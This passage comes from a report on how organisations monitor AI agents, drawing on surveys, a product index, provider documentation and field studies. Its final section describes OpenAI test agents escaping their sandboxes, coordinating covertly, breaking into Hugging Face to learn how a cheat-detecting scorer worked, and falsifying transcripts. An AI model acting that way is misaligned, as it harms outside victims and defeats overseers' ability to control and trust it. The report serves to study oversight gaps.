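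### Why the estimates are so far apart

Part of the difference arises because one survey counts firms and another counts workers. Suppose that 99 firms have ten employees each, one firm has 1,000, and only the big firm uses AI. Then 1% of firms use AI, but about half of all employees work for a firm that does. In the Census working paper, weighting by employment raises the US figure from 18% to 32%. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the 18% with an employment-weighted 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, so weighting explains only part of the gap. ONS, discussing similar estimates from surveys of executives, suggests that lower figures capture direct use by workers or business functions, while higher ones reflect executives' broad view of whether the firm uses any AI.

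Company size matters for the same reason. In Singapore's official survey, 23.9% of firms with fewer than 25 employees had adopted AI, compared with 76.4% of those with more than 500. Industry surveys usually cover larger companies. Mitchell (2026), in *Singapore agentic AI adoption rises to 51% in 2026*, reports a survey by the software company ServiceNow in which 51% of enterprises had adopted agents, up from 22% a year earlier. That is nearly twice the official Singapore figure for AI of any kind, but it is consistent with the 76.4% for the largest firms.

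The definition probably inflates the 51% as well, because a respondent who calls every AI assistant an agent would answer yes. ServiceNow surveyed 200 senior leaders, and only 10% had reworked their processes so that AI could complete multi-step tasks from end to end. A company can use agents without redesigning its processes, so the true figure may lie anywhere between 10% and 51%.

Other surveys of larger or more specialised firms fall in the same range. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026, in which nearly nine in ten reported regular AI use in at least one business function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* describes what appears to be the same survey and reports that about two in ten organisations, and 31% of larger enterprises, were scaling up coding agents. In finance,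 Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports a global survey in which over half of firms were experimenting with agents and about 21% had moved past the pilot stage. In 2026, probably only a few per cent of all firms run agents, while between a fifth and a half of large companies do.

Another source of error, which bears directly on monitoring, is that respondents can report only what they know about. ONS found that larger UK businesses were much more likely than smaller ones to be unsure how extensively they used AI and what share of their employees used it. The questions were new, and ONS treats the results as early indications. The finding makes sense, since the owner of a ten-person firm can see what staff are doing, while a technology director in a company of 10,000 has to rely on records. ONS also found that 55% of working people said they used AI for work or education,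 while 35% of businesses said they used it. Some of the difference is private study, but some is probably work that the business has not counted. Similarly, workers used AI for work tasks in 23% of US firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function.

In the UK Business Data Survey, only 12% of businesses that had a website and handled personal data said they collected such data through cookies, the small files that websites store on visitors' devices. The statisticians give several possible explanations, such as simple sites that need no cookies, but they also suspect that some businesses did not know what their websites did, especially where an outside company had built them. If businesses can be unaware of cookies after decades of use, they can easily be unaware of an agent that a recent software update added.

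### What security staff report about their own visibility

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, has asked about monitoring more directly, in surveys that companies selling security products commissioned. Strata, which sells identity software, paid for the survey behind *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Zenity, which sells security and governance tools for AI, paid for *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling software identities, commissioned *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026).

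| Sponsor | Responses | Fieldwork | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 285 | September–October 2025 | 21% keep a real-time list of agents; 28% can reliably trace agents' actions in all environments |
| Zenity | 445 | Late 2025 | 53% had agents exceed their intended permissions; 47% had an incident in the past year |
| Token Security | 418 | January 2026 | 68% are highly confident of their visibility; 82% discovered unknown agents in the past year; 65% had an incident |

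These respondents work in organisations where agents are already common. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that in another Cloud Security Alliance survey, conducted for the security company Aembit, just 15% said they had no agents in production. Such results describe the companies most likely to need monitoring, so they can't be applied to businesses in general.

The Strata survey has the most useful questions because they concern particular capabilities. It found that 21% of organisations had a real-time agent inventory and 32% had one that was not updated in real time, so just over half had an inventory of some kind. Another 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% did not know. Many of those with an inventory kept it in several places, such as a separate database and the company's identity system. An out-of-date inventory still helps an investigator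 find the owner of an old agent, but it will miss an agent that an employee set up yesterday.

Twenty-eight per cent could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments, 46% could do so in some, 9% could not do so at all, and 16% were unsure. Partial coverage matters because agents run in different places. Two-thirds of organisations ran them in public clouds, and more than a third ran them on their own premises. A company that can trace its cloud agents may be unable to explain an email that an agent on an office server sent.

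Of the same respondents, 45% reported end-to-end tracing of sessions and 43% reported audit logs that included context, yet only 28% could trace actions everywhere. Some companies must therefore have a tracing tool that does not cover all their agents, or that records events without linking them to a responsible person. Another 19% had none of the listed controls, and 17% did not know.

Many companies rely on human approval instead. In the Strata survey, 68% of respondents called human oversight essential or very important. They most often required approval for access to sensitive data (69%) and system changes (68%), followed by financial transactions (62%) and granting permissions (51%). The remaining companies either let agents do these things without approval or do not use agents for them. The difference is especially important for permissions, because an agent that can grant access may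 be able to expand its own.

In the Token survey, 53% of respondents let agents perform low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier ones, and only 13% described their agents as fully autonomous. But 59% monitored their agents mainly at intervals. Such checks can't stop a payment made between them, so a company that checks only at intervals has a monitoring gap, as defined here, for every action it can't reverse.

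### Confidence alongside unknown agents

In the Token survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident of their visibility into their company's agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. Because the two shares add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must have been highly confident despite having learned that their view had been incomplete.

They may have been overconfident, or they may have had good reason for their confidence because they scanned their networks and found agents that a company without a scanner would overlook. If so, some of the 82% are the better-run companies, and some of the 18% who found nothing did not look. To distinguish the two explanations, the survey would have to report how each organisation searched and how long the agents had been running.

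The press release also makes a stronger claim than the report page. The report page states that 82% "have discovered" such agents in the past year, but in its press release the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) wrote that "nearly all organizations (82%) have unknown AI agents running". An agent that the security team has discovered is no longer unknown, and the team may have shut it down months ago. The 82% figure is evidence that inventories were incomplete at some point in the year, but it cannot count agents that are still unknown, because respondents could not have known about them.

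Counting companies with at least one unknown agent can also make such agents look more common than they are. If each department has a 5% chance of running one, a company with two departments has about a 10% chance of having at least one, and a company with 40 departments has an 87% chance. A survey of large companies could therefore produce a figure like 82% even if 95% of departments had no unknown agents. A company with one forgotten test agent also counts the same as a company with a hundred unknown agents that can access customer accounts.

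A percentage of organisations cannot be converted into a percentage of agents without knowing how many agents each organisation runs. If one company logs all five of its agents and another logs none of its 500, half of the companies monitor their agents, but only 1% of the agents are monitored. In the Strata survey, 58% of respondents estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, which is too wide a range for this conversion. The Cloud Security Alliance also acknowledged that the answers reflected confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent.

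The Token survey also suggests that some unknown agents are ones that organisations once knew about but never fully retired. When an agent started work, 59% of organisations clearly documented its purpose and 68% reviewed its permissions. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. An agent that stays connected after its project ends may keep its access even after its owner moves to another job. A check at the point of approval would not catch this problem, because it arises later.

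The 21% figures for mature governance, real-time inventories and formal retirement of agents match by coincidence. They come from different questions, and two of them from different sets of security staff, so none is evidence for the others.

### Incidents that respondents report

In the Token survey, 65% of organisations reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* specifies that the damage figures cover only those organisations, of which 61% had data exposed, 43% suffered disruption and 35% lost money. These are about 40%, 28% and 23% of all respondents. The press release lists the larger percentages directly after the 65%, so a reader could easily mistake them for shares of everyone surveyed.

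In the Zenity survey, the share with an incident was 47%. Sampling error alone would rarely produce an 18-point gap between samples of this size. A real rise could explain part of the gap, though the surveys were only months apart. Differences in how respondents were recruited and how the questions were worded are at least as likely to matter. A "security incident involving an AI agent" is narrower than an "AI agent-related incident", which could include an agent that simply broke down.

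Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as an incident. In the Zenity survey, 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, while 47% reported a security incident in the past year. At least 6% of respondents therefore had an agent exceed its permissions but reported no incident in that period. It may have happened earlier, or they may have thought that an agent reading a file it should not have read was too minor to mention, though a privacy regulator might disagree.

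Poor monitoring can make the number of reported incidents too low or too high. A company that doesn't log its agents' actions will miss some incidents and may truthfully report none, and so look safe. Without good traces, a company may also blame an agent for something a person did through a shared account, or the reverse. Only 28% of the Strata respondents could reliably trace agents' actions everywhere, so many companies would struggle to show that an agent had caused a given incident. Self-reported rates are good evidence that incidents have become familiar to security staff, but they are poor evidence of how often agents cause harm and don't show how serious a typical case is.

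### How much the sponsors matter

A vendor can get a useful result without inventing data by influencing what a survey asks. Strata and Zenity helped to write the questions in the surveys they paid for, and sponsors tend to ask about the problems their products address. Token Security sells tools for discovering software identities, and its survey leads with undiscovered agents. The article on the Strata survey urges organisations to invest in "unified identity orchestration", which is what Strata sells. The published results do not show how many of the unknown agents turned out to be harmless.

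Respondents also have motives, which often bias the results in the opposite direction. Security managers do not like to admit that they lack a list of the systems they are supposed to protect, although some may report gaps to justify a larger budget. The wish to look competent probably inflates the figures for confidence, documentation and permission reviews. It also makes the low figures for inventories and tracing more believable, since those respondents were admitting a weakness.

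The finding that few organisations have complete, current oversight of their agents would also hold even if the survey figures were well off. In the Strata survey, 21% of organisations reported having a real-time inventory, and the true figure would have to be more than double that to be a majority. The 28% who could trace actions in all environments would have to be too low by more than 20 points. The gap between the incident rates shows that recruitment and wording could produce errors of that size, but here respondents would have to have understated their oversight, despite their interest in looking competent. The data are a year old, however, and some of the 32% who planned to build an inventory within twelve months have presumably done so.

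Official surveys, which vendors don't fund, show weaker but independent signs of the same problem. In the UK Business Data Survey, 17% of AI-using businesses had no policy on AI, and only 56% of large ones had a formal written policy. Among firms in Singapore that used AI or planned to, 37.5% of those with more than 500 employees had started or planned to develop AI governance policies, compared with 13.5% of those with fewer than 200. Writing a policy is easier than building a tracing system, so companies without a policy are unlikely to be far ahead on monitoring.

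DSIT's results look more reassuring, but they mostly describe work in which checking is already part of the job. Among UK businesses using AI, 84% said that people gave at least some input to its outputs or checked them, 67% said the checking was significant, and only 2% reported none. Nearly all of these businesses used AI to process and generate text, where an employee reads a draft before using it. The results don't cover what happens when an agent acts between checks.

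Sponsors and respondents probably have the least reason to distort "don't know" answers. In the Strata survey, 9% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had an agent inventory, 16% whether it could trace agents' actions, and 17% which monitoring controls it used. ONS, which used a different method and has no product to sell, found the same kind of uncertainty among large businesses. Someone else in the company may know the answers, but the respondents are often the people colleagues would ask after an incident.

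Researchers could learn more from surveys by replacing ratings with a small exercise. Respondents would pick one action that an agent took the previous week, find out who authorised it and what data it used, and report how long that took. Those who could not finish would reveal a monitoring gap without judging whether their governance was mature. The exercise would still miss agents that nobody in the company knew about, and finding those requires searching the company's systems.

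## Inspections and field studies: what products show and how people oversee them

Surveys record what managers believe about their oversight. Other researchers have tried to rely less on those beliefs by inspecting what agent products let customers see and by asking people who work with agents every day how they check them.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agent products as they stood on 31 December 2025. It records 45 facts about each, such as which actions need a user's approval and how to stop the agent. The products all handle general tasks, need no programming, and are either widely used or made by prominent companies. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, five operate a web browser, and thirteen are enterprise platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The Index leaves out specialised agents, such as those for legal work, and agents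 that companies build only for themselves.

Seven of the researchers filled in the entries from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a colleague reviewed each entry. They opened accounts and explored the products where they could, but ran no tests. The Index therefore shows what a careful buyer could learn about a product before using it, but much less of what happens once the product is running.

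### What the 30 products show

| Finding | Products |
|---|---|
| Detailed trace of the agent's actions, with its reasoning visible | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without a detailed trace of tool use | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop the agent, although it runs on its own | 4 |
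| Stable published identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| Web traffic that resembles an ordinary person's browser | 6 |
| No documented default of disclosing that it is AI | 21 |

The top three rows do not form a single scale, because the figure of 12 comes from a separate entry about usage statistics. A product can show a detailed trace of every run and still keep no statistics. A trace helps someone reconstruct one bad run, while statistics would show that an agent that normally runs 20 times a day has just run 2,000 times.

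The Index also counts what a user can see, but the user is often not the person responsible for oversight. An investigator can't use a trace that appeared on an employee's screen a week earlier and wasn't saved. Some of the ten products with detailed traces may not keep them in a form the deployer can retrieve, while some of the other twenty may keep good logs that ordinary users never see.

On some enterprise platforms, the only way to stop one faulty agent is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Two of the five browser agents give the user no easy way to step in before the task is finished. Agents built on six of the enterprise platforms can start when an email arrives or a database changes, and complete the task with nobody involved.

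Identifiers matter mainly to outsiders, such as a supplier whose website receives an order from an agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only product that cryptographically signed each web request, which lets the website confirm where the request came from. If an agent's traffic looks like it comes from a person's browser, the deployer cannot use the supplier's records to tell the agent's orders from those of its staff. Enterprise platforms generally leave it to the business that deploys the agent to tell people they are dealing with AI.

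### Why "none found" does not mean "none"

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None" when they had confirmed that a feature was absent and "None found" when they had found no public information about it. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, and 135 of those were among the 240 entries on safety and evaluation. For 21 products, they found no documented default on telling people that they are AI, so anywhere from none to all of the 21 might do so.

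An enterprise provider may describe its logging only to paying customers. The researchers also relied on documents in English and Mandarin, and may have missed others. However, they gave all 30 companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four sent substantive comments. A company with good monitoring had some reason to point it out, so the silence is mild evidence that features were missing, though companies ignore researchers' letters for many reasons. Whether a feature is missing or just undocumented matters less to a buyer, who can ask the provider about it but cannot plan an incident response around a stop button that may not exist.

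Products also change quickly. HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relationships, was one of the four companies with no documented way to stop an agent that runs on its own. By late September 2026, HubSpot's *Run agents and review output* described an inbox that lists each run with its status, the person who triggered it, its reasoning steps and the sources it used. Staff can filter the list for runs waiting for approval. Custom agents can only read information until somebody turns on write access. The instructions still mention no way to stop a run in progress, so there may be none, or HubSpot may explain it elsewhere.

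HubSpot's *Understand Agent Hub* describes a single list of all the agents in a customer's account. The list covers only agents that run in HubSpot, so it gives the customer only part of an agent inventory. The document also warns that deleting an agent is permanent and deletes all its associated data. A company that removes a faulty agent straight after an incident could destroy the evidence it needs. Staff can export the agent's runs as PDF files before deleting it.

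### What the provider sees and what the deployer sees

Staufer and colleagues use HubSpot's Breeze agents to show how responsibility is divided between companies. The customer builds an agent by filling in a template, chooses what triggers it and decides which actions need approval. Actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. HubSpot controls the software that runs the agent and automatically selects the model, which is always one of OpenAI's. HubSpot cannot anticipate everything customers will use their agents for, and customers have no way to inspect how the model behaves.

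Suppose a wholesaler sets up such an agent to email customers whenever their records change, and one morning the agent starts offering discounts the wholesaler never approved. The wholesaler can see its own instructions, the customer records and the complaints, but not whether the agent's underlying model changed overnight. HubSpot may know that the model changed, but it has no reason to think a discount is wrong, because only the wholesaler knows its own prices. OpenAI, which supplies the model, knows even less about the wholesaler's business. Each company could check everything it can see and find nothing unusual.

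The division is less sharp where one company makes both the model and the agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent. Even then, the company has limited control over what happens in outside tools the agent calls. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single party is clearly responsible, and that documents describing only the model may falsely reassure buyers.

Some of the evidence exists only on the deployer's side. Customer records change constantly, so by the time someone complains, they may no longer show what the agent read. The wholesaler would need to store the version of the instructions the agent used, the event that triggered the run, and the relevant data as they were at that moment. The contract determines who can demand the rest of the evidence from the provider.

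### The tools that providers sell to administrators

Since the Index's cutoff, providers have introduced or extended tools for listing agents, giving them identities and recording their actions. A provider's documentation is good evidence that a function exists, but not of how well it works. It is most credible where the provider admits a limit, because companies have no motive to invent limits.

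Microsoft has sold Agent 365, which brings a company's agents into one registry, to businesses since 1 May 2026, priced per user. In documentation for the earlier preview, Microsoft said every agent would receive its own identity and the registry would include "shadow agents", the industry's term for unknown agents. A registry can contain only the agents that somebody registers or that the software detects, and Microsoft gives no figure for how many agents the registry misses.

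The records come from Purview, Microsoft's product for data protection and compliance. When a company creates an agent in Agent 365, auditing starts automatically and covers the agent's exchanges with people, tools and other agents. Microsoft also documents several limits:

- Rules that stop sensitive data from leaving the company do not apply to an agent until an administrator adds it to them, as they would an employee.
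- If such a rule blocks an agent's message, the agent receives no notice of it, so its owner has to watch for blocked messages and deal with the consequences.
- The functions for legal searches and for retention rules cover the agent's exchanges with people but not its use of tools.
- The overview of agents shows those active in the past 30 days. An agent that runs once a quarter would be missing from it about two-thirds of the time.

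One practitioner tested part of this system in February 2026, before the general release. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that the log recorded administrators' changes only for agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, though coverage may have improved since. The log kept audit data for up to 180 days, or 365 with a more expensive licence, so if a customer complains about an action after eight months, the record may already have expired.

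In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 of Microsoft's public documents against 16 indicators. They found strong evidence of logging and of separate identities for agents, but little evidence of public incident disclosure and no commitment to emergency shutdown. The documents were most detailed on safety measures that overlapped with what Microsoft sells. In its guidance on recommended uses, Microsoft passed responsibility for safe deployment to customers. Like Staufer and colleagues, they warn that a measure missing from the documents may still exist, but they treat undocumented measures as less likely to be in place. This is reasonable for a company that publishes as much as Microsoft.

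Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is unusually direct about the limits of Claude Tag, an agent that works in a company's Slack channels and was in public beta when Anthropic described it. Anthropic tells administrators that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked". It also warns that the list of the agent's network requests can be incomplete. To trace an action, an administrator has to check the log of the service where it took place. The action normally appears there under an account that the company set up for the agent, or under an employee's name if the agent used that employee's personal connection. Customers on the most expensive plan can also retrieve transcripts that include tool calls and their results.

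Anthropic expanded its audit coverage of its other agents during 2026. In February, *Audit & Compliance*, an unofficial guide from Claude for Operators, warned that Anthropic's audit tools did not capture sessions in Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced transcripts for Cowork and Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The beta left out Claude Code's web version and sessions run through three large cloud companies, so two groups of developers in one company could use the same agent and leave very different records.

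What an organisation can see also depends on its plan and settings. Anthropic offers event monitoring for Cowork on its Team and Enterprise plans, but transcripts only on Enterprise. Cowork sends no events until an administrator sets a destination, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. Anthropic's *Visibility*, part of its training material for administrators, advises switching on recording before staff get access, because unrecorded activity cannot be recovered later.

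OpenAI's workspace agents can also run in Slack, where they have a gap similar to the one in Claude Tag. They generally use a shared connection or one that the agent's builder set up. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that Slack cannot pause a run to check the identity of each person who calls the agent. The connected application may then record the shared account, with the requester's name recorded only in Slack, so an investigator has to match the two records by time and content. HubSpot's automated runs raise a related problem because they use the permissions of the agent's owner, whoever or whatever triggered them.

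According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the audit logs also include changes administrators make to the controls on Codex, its coding agent. After an incident, an organisation can check whether somebody had loosened a restriction beforehand.

### How teams limit what they have to monitor

Many teams rely more on limiting what agents can do than on monitoring them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in use or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some percentages are based on far fewer answers.

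Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said that their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the order of tasks in advance. One agent, which prepares insurance approval requests for doctors, always checks the patient's coverage first, then the medical need and then the risks. Another investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers but cannot change the systems it examines. Other teams tested an agent's changes in an isolated copy before applying them, or gave the agent the same access rights as the person using it.

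These limits make oversight easier, because a reviewer can read a short, predictable run from start to finish. But a short run can still cause harm. The misdirected email in the running example took only about five steps, so a ten-step limit would not have stopped it.

People also do most of the checking. Of the 31 respondents who said how they evaluated their agents, 74% used human review and 52% used another AI model as a judge, often in combination. These figures include checks during development, so they don't show how many respondents watch agents at work. With so few answers, sampling error alone could move the 74% by about 15 points either way. Two of the teams interviewed had a model score its confidence in each of the agent's answers. They sent the doubtful answers to experts and checked a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, they would not discover when the model was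 confident about wrong answers.

Even a careful reviewer can't see some errors. The team behind the insurance agent often learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. Code is easier to check, because a developer can run it and see whether it works.

Only 3% of respondents ranked governance as their top challenge, while 38% chose technical performance, including reliability. Builders may see governance as another department's job, but that department depends on them to record the right fields. Older AI systems show a similar imbalance. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners who run systems such as fraud detectors. Teams in six groups tracked statistics on their model's predictions, teams in four tracked the actions that followed, and only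 one recorded which version of the decision rules was in force. Companies that monitor agents the same way will know more about what the model produced than about what was done with it.

Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and studied systems that had already reached users. They present their figures as a picture of leading practice, not as estimates for all companies. The typical deployer is probably less careful. The tight limits date from 2025, and teams may have relaxed them as models improved.

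### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, which sells coding agents. The developers were experienced, and 12 of the 17 used agents every day. They are about as well equipped to supervise an agent as anyone, so the weaknesses they describe are likely to be worse elsewhere.

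The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some wrote standing instructions or listed files the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. They drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. When they noticed trouble during a run, it was usually because the agent was taking too long or the conversation had gone on for too many turns. Correcting an agent partway through seldom worked well, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

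Skipping live monitoring made sense for these developers because their tasks were small, the agents finished quickly, and they could discard bad code before anyone used it. Checking only afterwards is much riskier when they, or colleagues who learned the habit from them, use agents to handle payments or messages.

When reviewing the finished work, the developers relied on four shortcuts. Each leaves room for particular errors.

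| Shortcut | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as an account of what it did | Steps that were not in the plan |
| Accepting code that passes its tests | Anything the tests do not cover, such as a deleted file |
| Skimming summaries, explanations and outputs | Mistakes in the details |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Errors that the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise |

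The agent under review produces most of these signals. It helps write the plan, explains its actions, summarises its changes and often writes the tests. One developer estimated that an agent's explanations of why it did something were wrong about 10% of the time but sounded just as confident as the correct ones. A log written by the software around the agent is better evidence because it records the actions themselves.

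Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. This check is less useful if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If each is wrong on one task in ten, independently of the other, both will be wrong on only one in a hundred. But if they always fail on the same tasks, both will be wrong on one in ten, so the second agent reassures the developer without reducing the risk. Agents that share a model are likely closer to the second case.

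Developers' oversight weakened when they had too much code to read or knew too little to judge it. They found agents' code harder to follow than their own, and there was far more of it. Each time they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month before, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it.

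Participants also took more care when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is sensible as long as the prototypes don't end up in production. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, since nobody could read everything an agent produces and still save time by using it. But the time saved benefits the developer, while an error mostly harms the deployer and its customers.

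### Where the survey answers hold up

The field studies largely support what companies report about how they oversee agents. Security staff told the Cloud Security Alliance that they require approval for sensitive actions and mostly check agents at intervals. Both field studies similarly describe people who set limits beforehand, approve at certain points and review afterwards. The low share of organisations that can trace agents' actions everywhere also fits the uneven traces in the Index and the limits that providers admit to. A company that uses several products has to combine records that vary in completeness, some under an agent's name and some under an employee's.

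The studies give much less support to answers about the quality of oversight. Most AI-using businesses in the UK government's DSIT survey said that people checked AI outputs significantly. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, the developer who read every line could honestly have given that answer, and so could those who looked at the plan and the test results. The surveys record whether someone reviews the outputs, but the interviews suggest that what reviewers read varies enormously. Security staff's high confidence in visibility is open to a similar doubt, because a transcript counts as visibility even if nobody opens it.

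New tools could widen this difference. A company that buys a registry can truthfully report that it has an agent inventory, even if the registry misses agents its staff set up elsewhere. None of these studies compared a company's answers with its logs. Pan and colleagues are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which would make that comparison possible.

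## Incident reports and outside reviews: what was noticed, when and by whom

A serious incident tests what a company believed about its oversight, because someone has to work out from the logs what the agents did. In the fullest example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer of these agents, and few companies can spend as much on monitoring theirs.

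### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents nevertheless made contact through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

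Some of the test's tasks were impossible, though its makers had not intended this. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI did not check transcripts this way, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

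Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew this was outside their task.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. Its own account gives this sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
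| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network; responders traced it to ExploitGym and found a message board | Let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic crashed an internal software service; responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Replaced the service, revoked credentials, blocked the flaw, and resumed testing on 7 July |
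| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of account permissions | Stopped the tests and investigated |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Contacted Hugging Face and established the connection |

OpenAI had warning signs before July. The responders of 27 June knew that agents were exchanging messages, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board in early July. OpenAI therefore fixed the flaw that the agents had exploited but did not address their cooperation. The day after testing resumed, agents found another way to leave each other messages. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in 55 days after an employee first saw the message board and 23 days after the first security alert.

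Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The alerts were probably harder to interpret at the time than they look in a table, because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test may be doing its task. But that explanation does not apply to the discovery on 5 July, when responders found an unauthorised administrator account on a service that every agent was supposed to use only for installing software.

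### Why the victim noticed first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion with software that uses an AI model to separate real security signals from noise. The company locked the intruding agents out on 13 July. It then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. The log showed which credentials and data the intruders had touched, but not who they were or which model they used.

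On 17 July, OpenAI read about the break-in and asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already cancelled because the intruders had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had records identifying the agents, Hugging Face had records of the damage, and a few matching credentials and account names linked the two sets of records.

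The discovery also depended on luck. The 19 July alert came from later activity against OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, or not at all.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It had to switch to a freely available model running on its own machines. Other companies could have the same problem, so those that plan to use AI to investigate agents should check beforehand whether the model will process this kind of evidence.

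### What investigators could reconstruct

Wijk and colleagues had over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, an unusually rich set of records. They estimate that these records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones. They established who started the board, who found the credentials and how the attack spread, but not why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The attack faded largely because those agents stopped, well before OpenAI knew about it.

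Agents had learned to falsify transcripts by making them show one command while another ran, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents meant to fool the scorer, not human investigators. More skilful falsification would be harder to find, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule it out. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because the entries were already false when they were recorded. A deployer would need a second record from a part of the system that the agent cannot reach.

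Another difficulty was that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators left most of the reading to AI agents. Over six days on OpenAI's premises, the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits from the company. The AI agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an attacking agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues warn that such summaries may have made the attacking agents look better than they were.

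The investigation is strong evidence of what the agents did but no evidence of how well OpenAI monitored them, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out the effectiveness of safeguards, the full extent of the damage and OpenAI's own response. OpenAI's own account is therefore the only source for the sequence of missed warnings. That account is believable where it embarrasses the company, since OpenAI had no reason to invent an alert that it failed to act on.

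OpenAI says that the monitors it now runs, which read agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This deserves more doubt than its less flattering claim, because OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it made that judgement, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. An alert might not have been enough either, because on 27 June a person received one and let the test continue. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this new rule may matter more than the monitors.

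Neither company has said how much the incident cost. Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI rebuilt part of its research infrastructure, withdrew the internal model behind most of the attack along with its derivatives, and faces a lawsuit by the state of California. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

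### Intrusions that went unnoticed for months

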